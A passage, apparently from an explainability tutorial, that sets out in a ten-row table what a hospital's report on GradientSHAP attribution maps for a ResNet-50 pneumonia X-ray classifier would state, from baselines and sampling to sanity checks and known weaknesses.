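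The hospital's report should also name the software version and, for any Grad-CAM map, the layer. It should give the results of the direct edits with their controls, since those answer the original question. For the GradientSHAP maps, the ten items would look like this:

| Item | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Model and class score | ResNet-50, its training data, and the pneumonia logit |
| Features and display | Pixels, added up inside the code's rectangle, with signs kept |
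| Baselines | 50 X-rays from other scanners, with a matching share of pneumonia |
| Treatment of missing features | Pixels blended with background X-rays chosen without regard to the image |
| Path and sampling | Random points on straight lines from the background X-rays to the image |
| Axioms | Implementation invariance, and completeness with enough draws |
| Approximation error | Number of draws, random seeds, and variation in the code's total |
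| Sanity checks | Change in the map after randomising the network's weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | Predicted and measured effects of removing the code, and change in the map under slight noise |
| Known weaknesses | No credit for pixels that match the background, speckle, and blends unlike real X-rays |
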